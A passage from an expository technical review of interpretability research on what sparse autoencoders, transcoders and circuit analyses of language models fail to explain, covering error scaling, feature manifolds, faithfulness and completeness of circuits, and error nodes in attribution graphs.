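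The newest scaling study, from November 2026, shows two other ways to misread a floor. Koriagin and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, varying the dictionary size, the length of training and the number of distinct activations, with an average of 32 features active. They fitted

explained variance = E∞ − A·D^−α − B·N^−β,

where D is the dictionary size and N is the amount of training data, discounted for repetition. The estimated ceiling E∞ was 76.0 percent, and the best SAE reached 72.0 percent.

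Short training can look like a floor. The table gives the best explained variance for each dictionary size at two lengths of training.

| Features in the dictionary | 128 million training tokens | 1.28 billion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 63.9% | 65.3% |
| 32,000 | 66.1% | 68.1% |
| 64,000 | 66.5% | 70.3% |
| 128,000 | 67.3% | 72.0% |

With the shorter training, going from 32,000 to 128,000 features added only 1.2 percentage points, which could be mistaken for a plateau. With ten times as much training, the same increase added 3.9 points. The gain from each doubling still shrank, from 2.8 points to 2.2 and then 1.7, and the estimated ceiling of 76 percent comes from extending that trend. Koriagin and colleagues give no margin of error for the ceiling because each result comes from a single training run.

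The ceiling also depends on how many features may be active. A different type of SAE, with only 32,000 features but about 100 active at a time, explained 76.3 percent of the variance in the same layer, slightly more than the supposed ceiling. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the constant falls from about 0.20 to 0.18 as k, the number of active features, rises from 32 to 128. Some of the error that seems irreducible may therefore come from ordinary features that the sparsity limit excludes. Similarly, sequencing raised the 45 percent ceiling for height in genetics by measuring more variants with the same additive model.

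Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, analysed 844 released SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Only six layers had the three or more dictionary sizes needed to estimate a floor, and larger dictionaries had received different amounts of training from smaller ones. At those six layers, the estimated floor was higher where the activations were more curved, as it would be if part of the remainder were structure the SAEs miss. Zaher and colleagues regard this evidence as only suggestive and leave open whether the floor would persist in much larger dictionaries.

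## What sparse autoencoder error contains

Scaling curves show how quickly SAE error shrinks, but little about what it contains. Researchers can also examine the error itself, x − x̂, for each token. Everything in it comes from either the network or the SAE.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues found that a linear regression on the activation can predict much of the error. They used SAEs that other teams had released for two of Google's Gemma 2 models and for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted each regression on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations and tested it on the rest, measuring R², the share of variance that the regression predicts.

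The analysis has three steps:

1. Predict the size of the error. Find the vector a for which a · x comes closest to ‖x − x̂‖², the squared length of the error. R² was mostly between 70 and 95 percent, though lower in the first and last few layers.

2. Predict the error itself. Find the matrix B for which Bx comes closest to x − x̂. This is harder, because the regression has to get the direction right as well as the length. R² ranged from 15 to 72 percent. Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error.

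3. Subtract the prediction. What remains, x − x̂ − Bx, is the nonlinear error. As a share of the variance in the activations, it is roughly FVU × (1 − R²), with R² taken from step 2.

Larger dictionaries leave less error, but regression predicts a smaller share of it. In the middle layers these changes roughly cancelled, so the nonlinear error, the part regression doesn't predict, stayed about the same. Suppose a small SAE leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained and regression predicts half of that error, so the nonlinear part is 15 percent of the variance. If a larger SAE leaves 20 percent and regression predicts a quarter of it, the nonlinear part is still 15 percent. Engels and colleagues found this pattern at layer 12 of the smaller Gemma model and layer 20 of the larger one when they compared SAEs with similar numbers of active features. On individual tokens, too, the linear error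 shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same.

At the other layers tested, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, though there were fewer SAEs to compare. Allowing more active features also reduced it. If nonlinear error does stay constant at a given sparsity, it would account for much of the constant term in SAE scaling. Some linear error would also remain, because the fitted curve for the larger model levelled off above the nonlinear error.

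SAEs tend to make their reconstructions too short, but this doesn't fully explain why their errors are predictable. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10 percent shorter than the original activations. If the regression were only correcting for this by adding back a fraction of the activation x, its predictions would have a cosine similarity with x near 1. The actual figure was about 0.5. Except in the first few layers, regressions on the token's identity, the length of the activation or the model's loss predicted the size of the error much less accurately than regressions on the full activation.

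### Why unlearned features would make the error predictable

Suppose an activation x contains three features at right angles to one another, and the SAE has learned only two. The error is then the part of x along the third direction. A matrix that keeps only this part predicts the error perfectly.

The size of the error is predictable for a similar reason. Suppose feature directions are at right angles to each other, and each unlearned feature i is either absent or present at a fixed strength sᵢ along a direction yᵢ. The squared length of the error is then the sum of sᵢ² over the unlearned features present on that token. If a is the sum of sᵢyᵢ over all the unlearned features, a · x equals this squared length. The prediction is approximate when strengths vary or directions are only nearly at right angles.

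Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that much of the linear error consists of ordinary features that the dictionary has not yet learned. Their model of the error has three parts:

error = unlearned features + dense part + introduced error.

The dense part is anything in the activation that a few directions cannot represent, such as noise or some kinds of nonlinear feature. The introduced error consists of inaccuracies in how the SAE represents features it has learned, such as slightly wrong strengths or directions.

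But predictability alone does not prove that the error consists of unlearned features. Regression can predict any signal confined to directions the SAE ignores, including a dense signal present on every token. Engels and colleagues expect the linear error to contain some of this dense signal too. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats dense structure as a proposed explanation, since nobody has yet identified such structure in a trained model's activations.

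Unlearned features can also produce error that looks nonlinear. To check their method, Engels and colleagues treated SAE reconstructions as real activations, so that they knew every feature. They removed some features and added known amounts of noise to imitate the dense part and the introduced error. The method's estimates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the true amounts.

Engels and colleagues then tried activations made from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. This time the method failed even without noise. Regression could not consistently account for the error, even though all of it consisted of hidden features. They point out that random directions are a poor imitation of a language model's activations. Still, the method is reliable only if the undiscovered features are arranged much like the ones SAEs have already found, and nobody can check that directly.

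Another way to test the idea is to make the missing features easier to learn. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for the Gemma 2 models on 195,000 medical questions and answers instead of general text. With the same number of features as Google's general-purpose SAEs, theirs explained 15 to 20 percent more variance. The remaining error was smaller and less linearly predictable, as expected if the SAEs had learned features that were previously part of the linear error. Some of the gain may have come from the uniform format of the questions, which an SAE could learn with few features.

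Training text can also lack the features altogether. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) tested whether the errors of SAEs trained on web text contained structure that a better dictionary would have captured. The clearest cases were on whitespace in code, where it matters far more than in ordinary prose. The paper also shows mathematically that even an optimal dictionary can leave a real feature in the error if the feature varies widely while the dictionary's features are inactive.

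### How the linear and nonlinear errors differ

If the linear error contains more unlearned features than the nonlinear error, a new SAE should reconstruct it better. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from an SAE with about 16,000 features, for which the two parts were about equal in size. The FVU was 0.54 for the linear error and 0.59 for the nonlinear error. Features from the linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher for interpretability, measured by whether a language model's description of a feature could be used to predict when it would be active.

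Both differences are in the expected direction but small. The new SAE also left more than half of the linear error unexplained, so the experiment does not show that this part consists mainly of sparse features.

Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error carry information that the network uses. Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction in turn and measured how much of the lost prediction quality returned. The improvement was roughly proportional to the size of the part, perhaps slightly more for the linear error.

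The encoder, the half of the SAE that chooses which features to activate and how strongly, is probably not the main source of the nonlinear error. It makes this choice with one quick calculation, so it may miss better combinations. Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, a slower method that searches for a good combination for each activation, while keeping the same dictionary and number of active features. Total FVU fell by only 3 to 5 percent, and the nonlinear error hardly changed. The directions in the dictionary could still be wrong, since this experiment didn't change them.

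Information from elsewhere in the network helped a little more. For one SAE at layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, SAE reconstructions from each of the preceding components predicted 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error. The layer 20 reconstruction itself predicted 50 percent, but this figure is hard to interpret because the nonlinear error is calculated partly from that reconstruction.

These tests support a real difference between linear and nonlinear error, but "nonlinear" means only that a linear regression fails to predict that part of the error. Engels and colleagues think the nonlinear error comes mostly from mistakes the SAE introduces. If so, a constant amount of it would be a limitation of the SAE and would not by itself show that the network stores information in nonlinear features.

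### Whether SAE errors are unusually harmful

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors change a network's predictions more than random errors of the same size. He replaced activations in the smallest GPT-2 model with their SAE reconstructions, and then with randomly chosen points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, as measured by KL divergence. Rescaling the reconstructions to the length of the original activations did not remove the difference.

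SAE errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. This looked like a sign that SAEs were missing something especially important, but random errors may be a poor comparison. Suppose a network has 1,000-dimensional activations but uses only 500 of the dimensions. A random error puts about half its squared length into dimensions that have no effect. An SAE error lies mostly in the dimensions where real activations vary, so more of it affects the network.

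Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with more realistic random errors. They used the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the text, and, separately, the difference between two artificial activations generated with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Neither error included the activation they were changing. An earlier attempt at a better baseline had moved each activation towards another one, which partly erased the original and made the baseline look more harmful than it should.

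Both kinds of realistic error were generally about as harmful as SAE errors. The match was nearly exact at layer 6, but results varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappears in the follow-up work, which is true on average but leaves out the variation between layers.

One would expect this match if SAE errors consisted of unlearned features. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real activations is also a random mixture of features. SAE errors did about as much damage as these differences. But the artificial errors, which reproduced only the overall spread of the activations, did nearly the same damage as the real differences. The test therefore can't distinguish unlearned features from dense structure that varies along the same directions.

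Another test does suggest that the features already found are an incomplete description. Small changes to a real GPT-2 activation barely affect the model's output until they reach a certain size, which produces a plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features, imitating some statistical and geometric properties of real ones, and found that they lacked these plateaus. Real activations seem to have a property that random collections of SAE features lack, although this could be as simple as which features occur together.

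### Curved features and tiling

An ordinary SAE feature is a single direction, and only its strength varies. Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. Language models often represent the days of the week as points around a circle, with Sunday between Saturday and Monday. A circle lies in a plane, so no single direction can represent it. Researchers call a curved shape like this a feature manifold.

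An SAE can represent a circle in two ways. It can use four directions that point up, down, left and right, and reconstruct every point exactly by activating at most two of them. Or it can use many directions spaced around the circle, each active only for nearby points, which is called tiling. If one feature is active at a time, 4 evenly spaced directions leave 18 percent of the variance unexplained, 8 leave 5 percent and 24 leave 0.6 percent. When the number of directions, n, is large, the error falls in proportion to 1/n². Curvature alone therefore does not set a permanent lower limit on the error, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also notes, but tiling uses many dictionary entries on one concept.

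Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled when tiling would stop an SAE from finding rare features. They treat training as a budgeting problem. An SAE has N dictionary entries and assigns nᵢ of them to the i-th most common feature in the network. It tries to minimize

Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ),

where pᵢ is how often the feature occurs and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on it with nᵢ entries. The model makes two assumptions:

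pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α) and Lᵢ(n) ∝ n^−β.

A large α means that frequencies fall quickly from common features to rare ones. A small β means that the loss on a manifold falls slowly as entries are added, so more entries would still reduce it even after many have been added.

In the best allocation, one more entry brings the same benefit wherever it goes. For feature i, that benefit is proportional to pᵢ · nᵢ^−(1+β). Setting it equal for all features gives

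nᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)/(1+β).

If α is less than β, the exponent's magnitude is less than 1, so most dictionary entries go to the many rarer features, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, the most common manifolds take up a fixed share of the dictionary however large it becomes, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, for example, making the dictionary 1,000 times larger would multiply the number of features found by only about 316.

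Even a single manifold can severely reduce the number of features an SAE finds. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million entries in which the most common feature was a manifold with β far below α, and every other feature needed only one entry. The SAE found just 3 million features because nearly all its entries tiled the manifold.

A simple circle should be harmless, since its β is about 2. By a similar calculation, a D-dimensional manifold has a β of about 2/D, which falls below 0.5 only when D is greater than four. The danger comes from common features that curve through many dimensions. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs face this problem, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of a network's features. Measured scaling curves do not help much, because in their model the loss falls as N^−α or N^−β, whichever is slower, and which one applies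 can't be read from the curve.

They also found that when the points on an artificial manifold varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction, SAEs stopped benefiting from extra dictionary entries early on and did not tile the manifold. If real features vary in strength this way, SAEs may not waste much of their dictionaries on manifolds.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found curved manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B that represent days, years, colours, ages and temperatures. The model appears to use them, because its predictions changed smoothly when the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday.

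Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on one layer and examined those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. For each manifold, they selected the most useful SAE features one at a time and measured how much of the manifold's shape the selected features could reconstruct. The SAEs needed many more features than the manifold had dimensions. For the manifold of calendar years, most SAEs had some features that tracked the year's last digit and so recurred every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. The researchers call this mixture of overlapping, partly redundant features dilution.

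An SAE that reconstructs a manifold well must preserve the manifold's shape somewhere in its features, even if no single feature shows it. Curved structure can therefore be hidden in the variance an SAE explains as well as in its error. In the same way, a sum of separate genetic effects can hide an interaction between genes.

Bhalla and colleagues partly reassembled the manifolds by grouping features that were active together or excluded one another. This recovered manifolds for temperature and colour, and a manifold for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing that they had not been looking for. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions did not work. They describe grouping by activity as an unreliable workaround, because many features take part in several concepts at once.

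### When the explained part is also wrong

An SAE can explain most of the variance while getting nearly all of the individual features wrong. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this with artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They created 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They set the SAEs' dictionary size and number of active features to the true values, which researchers don't know for real networks.

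When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43 percent. It keeps a fixed number of features for every activation. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, so the problem was solvable, but the other three still recovered almost none while explaining about 67 percent of the variance.

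The failure to learn rare features fits the idea that the remainder consists of many tiny effects. But even in the test where all features were equally frequent, three designs learned a wrong set of directions that still reconstructed the activations fairly well. Adding the missing features to such a dictionary would not fix it, because most of its existing entries are wrong.

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values. In another, they let the directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. In a third, they fixed the encoder weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. The table gives results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

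| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near random start | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Identifying a concept from one feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Identifying a concept from five features | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

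Guessing would score 0.5 in the concept tests. Features that stayed near their random starting values also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A high interpretability score is weak evidence in any case, because *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that SAEs could score well even on an untrained GPT-2 model with random weights.

Partly random SAEs match trained ones mainly when their directions can still move during training, and the limit on that movement is loose. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any real feature at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the "near random" features could have learned a great deal.

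Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of up to 0.31 to a real feature. The variance explained fell to 0.691, but the score for identifying a concept from one feature was still 0.637 and the editing score was still 0.681. SAEs with completely fixed directions or encoders reconstructed activations much worse. Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 of the paper's comparisons, but were significantly better at identifying concepts in only 21 of 30 and at editing facts in only 20 of 30.

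Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, and do not conclude that SAEs fail to find real features. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* supports that criticism. It found that two measures in the most widely used set of SAE tests are too unreliable to use, and that the others are noisy and often poor at distinguishing SAEs. A near tie between a trained SAE and a partly random one may therefore mean only that the test can't detect the difference.

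Comparing separate training runs gives more direct evidence that reconstruction does not determine an SAE's features. Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on feature strengths to a GPT-2 SAE. The penalty changed the number of active features and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction by less than 1 percent, but it raised the share of the 50 most important features that had a match in another run from 6.4 to 94.9 percent.

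Some features are more stable than this. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches in a second training run for 91.8 percent of features in a dictionary of 512, but for only 54.5 percent in a dictionary of about 33,000. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that some mismatches are harmless, because two runs can tile the same manifold differently and both represent it correctly. The group of features would then be more meaningful than any one of them. Korznikov's test with five features at a time gives this idea only modest support, since trained SAEs outperformed the best partly random ones by 3 to 8 percent.

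Recurring features can still divide concepts misleadingly. Every labrador is a dog, so a feature for labradors is active only when the feature for dogs is. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* shows that an optimal dictionary with a dog feature has to mix some of the labrador direction into that feature, even if the network stores the two directions at right angles. The SAE would then reconstruct dogs more accurately on average, but its dog feature would no longer represent only the general concept of a dog.

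Better reconstruction also does not guarantee that an SAE's features account for the network's behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one location in Google's Gemma 3 1B on three simple language tasks. It used the separate effects of features to predict whether a combination of them would help or hurt the model's answer, and measured how often the prediction was wrong. The correlation between this error rate and FVU was between −0.11 and −0.01, so predictions of combined effects were no better for SAEs with less unexplained variance.

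## What circuits leave unexplained

Circuit researchers try to explain a network's behaviour directly, so they measure the remainder as lost task performance instead of lost variance. A circuit can score well and still leave a large remainder, because a network may have several routes to the same answer, and a heavily ablated network may use a route that the intact one never uses.

### Faithfulness and a 26-head circuit

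Let m be a score on some task, such as how strongly a model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. Write M for the full model, C for the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ for the model with every component ablated. Faithfulness is then

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model −1 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Unlike a share of variance, faithfulness can exceed 1, because some ablated components may have been lowering the full model's score.

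The best-known circuit in a language model supplies the missing name after openings like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the smallest GPT-2 model arrives at "Mary". The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use this signal to steer attention away from "John", and heads called name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

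Their score was the logit difference, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right name and the wrong one. The full model averages 3.56, a ratio of about 35 to 1. Wang and colleagues then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three different names, which preserves the grammar but removes the clue that one name is repeated. The score fell by 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87 percent of the full model's performance. (They divided by the full score without subtracting an ablated baseline.)

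The circuit leaves out more than the other 13 percent. Each layer of GPT-2 also has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately, and Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running. When they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 87 percent therefore depends partly on MLPs, which the circuit doesn't describe.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a failure of the full model. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 percent of the time, up from less than 1 percent. An extra mention of John, the name already repeated, had no such effect.

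### Backup heads and completeness

Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers they knew of to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads compensated. They added the eight most influential of these backup heads to the circuit. Four closely resembled the ordinary name movers, while the others behaved differently before the ablation. The researchers suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, had produced the backups, but they did not test this.

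Backup heads show why a circuit needs to be complete as well as faithful. Suppose a model has two identical routes to an answer and needs only one. A circuit containing one route is perfectly faithful. But if researchers ablate that route in both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails while the model carries on. Wang and colleagues therefore required that for every set K of components in the circuit,

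|m(C without K) − m(M without K)|

should be small. With 26 heads there are 67 million such sets, so they could test only a sample. The gap was small when they chose sets at random or removed whole groups of similar heads. When they built up a set one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original score. Most of the sets they found this way mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could say what they had in common.

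A smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right name scored within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But it failed the completeness test much more easily. Adding real components to a circuit can therefore lower its faithfulness.

### Why one kind of ablation misses redundant parts

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use logic gates to explain the problem. The table shows the output for different ways two components can feed into a third.

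| How the components combine | Both intact | One ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND (both needed) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR (either is enough) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Most methods for finding circuits use noising. They start with the intact network, corrupt one component at a time, and keep the components whose corruption changes the output. This finds both parts of an AND or a sum, but neither part of an OR, because either part is enough to preserve the output. Denoising starts with a corrupted run and restores one component at a time. It finds both parts of an OR but neither part of an AND, because restoring one part is not enough to recover the output.

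Some noising methods remove components one at a time without restoring them. When either of two components is enough to produce a behavior (an OR), these methods discard the first one they test, because removing it changes nothing, and must then keep the second. The resulting circuit is faithful but lacks half the mechanism, and a search that rewards small circuits will select it over the complete one.

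Chen, Zhu and colleagues searched GPT-2 using both noising and denoising. They classified connections that only noising found as AND, those that only denoising found as OR, and those that both found as sums. Removing one OR connection barely changed the output, as expected, and OR connections typically linked backup routes for the same function. The classification is reliable only if both searches keep about the same number of connections. Otherwise, a sum can be misclassified as AND or OR.

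Geneticists have less trouble with this kind of redundancy because a population contains people with every combination of common variants. If half the population carries each of two variants and either one is enough to raise a trait, each variant still has half its full effect on average, which a GWAS can detect. Noising does not measure that average because it tests each component only with all the others intact. Ablating random subsets of components would come closer to what a GWAS measures.

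### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

Attention heads are large components that do many unrelated jobs, so later researchers built circuits from learned features instead. These features do not fully reconstruct the activations, which leaves another remainder. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) shows this remainder in its attribution graphs.

Transcoders resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each feature takes its input from the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP's output with these predictions gives a replacement model. On an 18-layer research model, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more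 capable Anthropic model, the error was 21.7 percent with 30 million features.

Small errors at each layer compound. The replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on only 50 percent of test prompts. The prompts were harder than average, since Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original answered correctly with less than 80 percent confidence.

To study a single prompt, they therefore made three changes to the replacement model:

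1. They recorded the reconstruction error at every layer and token and added it back as a constant. Each of these constants is an error node.

2. They froze the attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each head copies from each earlier token, at the values the original model had computed.

3. They froze the factors by which the model rescales its activations.

The adjusted model reproduces the original output exactly, but only because the error nodes add whatever the features missed. Its features affect one another linearly, up to the threshold at which each becomes active. The edge from feature s to feature t has weight A = a·w, where a is the activation of s and w is its direct effect on t per unit of activation. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher tracing an answer backwards has to stop there.

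Ameisen and colleagues measure how often this happens with two scores. Take the absolute size of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. Then walk backwards from the output, choosing among the edges at each node in proportion to their size. Every walk ends at either a token of the prompt or an error node. The replacement score is the probability that it ends at a token. The completeness score is more lenient: it is the average share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error node, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. (This is a different quantity from the completeness that Wang and colleagues tested.)

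The table compares cross-layer transcoders with per-layer ones, each with 10 million features. The two scores come from one prompt and the path lengths from another, so none of the figures is an average over many prompts.

| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average steps from prompt to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the two kinds of graph have about the same amount of error at each step. Path length can explain most of the difference in replacement scores. If each step has an 80 percent chance of avoiding an error node, a walk of 2.3 steps avoids all error nodes with probability 0.8^2.3, or 0.60. For 3.7 steps at 78 percent, the probability is 0.40. Both are close to the replacement scores in the table.

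However, the shorter paths may not reflect how the original model works. On a prompt about capital cities, the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain in which features for Copenhagen activated one another from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph merged them all into features at the first layer. This graph is easier to read, but it describes a different mechanism if the original model does pass the information along step by step. Ameisen and colleagues also changed features in both the adjusted model and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers.

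Error nodes can hide an entire mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what triggered the refusal. They attribute error nodes partly to dictionaries too small to hold every concept, which resembles the explanation that missing heritability comes from many tiny effects. Larger dictionaries improved both scores, with diminishing returns.

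Researchers at Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode later repeated much of this work on smaller open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that cross-layer transcoders generally scored better on GPT-2, though not dramatically, even with the same number of parameters. They still couldn't trace the important circuits in many graphs because error nodes were too common. They also fine-tuned one set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. This reduced the KL divergence between the predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

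The explained part also shows signs of missing structure. Some researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show separate features for particular combinations of digits, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Each graph can explain its own sum without showing the general method.

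### The missing account of attention

The attribution graphs held attention patterns fixed, so they could not explain why heads attended to particular words, and adding transcoder features would not have changed this. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph showed that information flowed from the first "Sally" to the output, but not why the heads had attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed the letter B leading to the answer B, but not how the model had picked the option with the right year. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that such graphs were essentially useless when the important computation happened in attention.

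A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. Before normalization, the attention that a head directs from token q to an earlier token k depends on

x_qᵀ W x_k,

where x_q and x_k are the activations at the two tokens and W is a matrix belonging to the head. If each activation is a sum of feature directions dᵢ with strengths fᵢ, plus a constant and an SAE error, multiplying out gives

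Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(q) fⱼ(k) dᵢᵀ W dⱼ,

plus terms that involve the constants and errors. Every term in the double sum belongs to a pair of features, one at each token. The effect of either feature depends on the strength of the other, as in epistasis, so no sum of separate effects can represent it. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and pair of tokens.

In the Aunt Sally example, features for the names of aunts and uncles appeared at both tokens and together increased the attention between them. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features at the first "Sally" in the relevant heads, the model predicted common aunts' names instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to features marking an option as correct, and moving those features to another option shifted the answer.

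Backup heads also appeared in the Aunt Sally example, where Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3 to 10 percent of all heads to get the full effect. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough, probably because the other heads could no longer compensate.

The new method added structure that the first graphs lacked, but it has limits. Its formula scores each earlier token, but a head's attention to one token also depends on the scores of all the others. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that matter because they reduce attention to other tokens. The method also did not solve the problem of reconstruction error. They had to switch from transcoders to SAEs at every layer because the alternatives they tried accumulated so much error across layers that error nodes dominated the graphs. The switch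 made the effects of features through MLPs nonlinear again.

### What the error nodes do in one circuit

Few researchers have studied what error nodes contribute to a particular circuit. A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, did so for one grammatical task in Google's Gemma 2 2B and published preliminary results. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb has to agree with "girls". The team used sparse feature circuits, a method by Samuel Marks and colleagues that builds circuits from SAE features and error nodes and keeps the nodes with the largest estimated effects.

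A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.833, but the mean was misleading. Calculating faithfulness involves dividing by the difference between the full model's score, m(M), and the ablated model's score, m(∅), which is near zero when the full model is unsure of the answer. If the full model scores 0.1 above the ablated model and the circuit scores 0.5 above it, faithfulness is 5, and a few such prompts can dominate the average. The team therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model clearly preferred the right verb, and mean faithfulness fell to 0.526.

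Even that figure does not describe a typical prompt, because the circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on most of the others. If the circuit lacked only many small, independent contributions, we would expect every score to be a little lower. Near-total failure suggests that those prompts depend on a component or route that the circuit lacks, though the team did not identify one. The team selected nodes using an approximation that takes less compute than the one Marks and colleagues used, so their figure does not correct the published results.

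They then replaced nearly all the error nodes at the last word before the verb with their averages, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring the 25 most important ordinary features in layers 18 and 19 raised it to about 0.75 to 0.85. This suggests that much of the error nodes' effect passes through features that the SAEs capture in later layers. The team favoured the explanation that the model computes some features gradually over several layers, and that an SAE trained on one layer misses the intermediate steps. But the error nodes could also contain ordinary features that the SAEs had not learned, or older, redundant versions of the same mechanism.

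A reader suggested that removing the error might simply push activations outside their normal range, causing later layers to malfunction. Putting it back would then help even if it held no information about the subject of the sentence. The reader proposed testing the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. One of the team replied that this explanation was plausible but did not account for another result. When the team inserted error nodes from a sentence whose subject differed in number into the original, the model shifted towards the other verb form. The error therefore seemed to carry information specific to the sentence. The reader agreed that this greatly weakened the objection, but noted that both explanations could be partly right. The team's write-up does not include the proposed test.

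### Small circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Another way to avoid reconstruction error is to train a network whose own components are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each component connected to few others. The researchers built circuits from these components without SAEs or error nodes.

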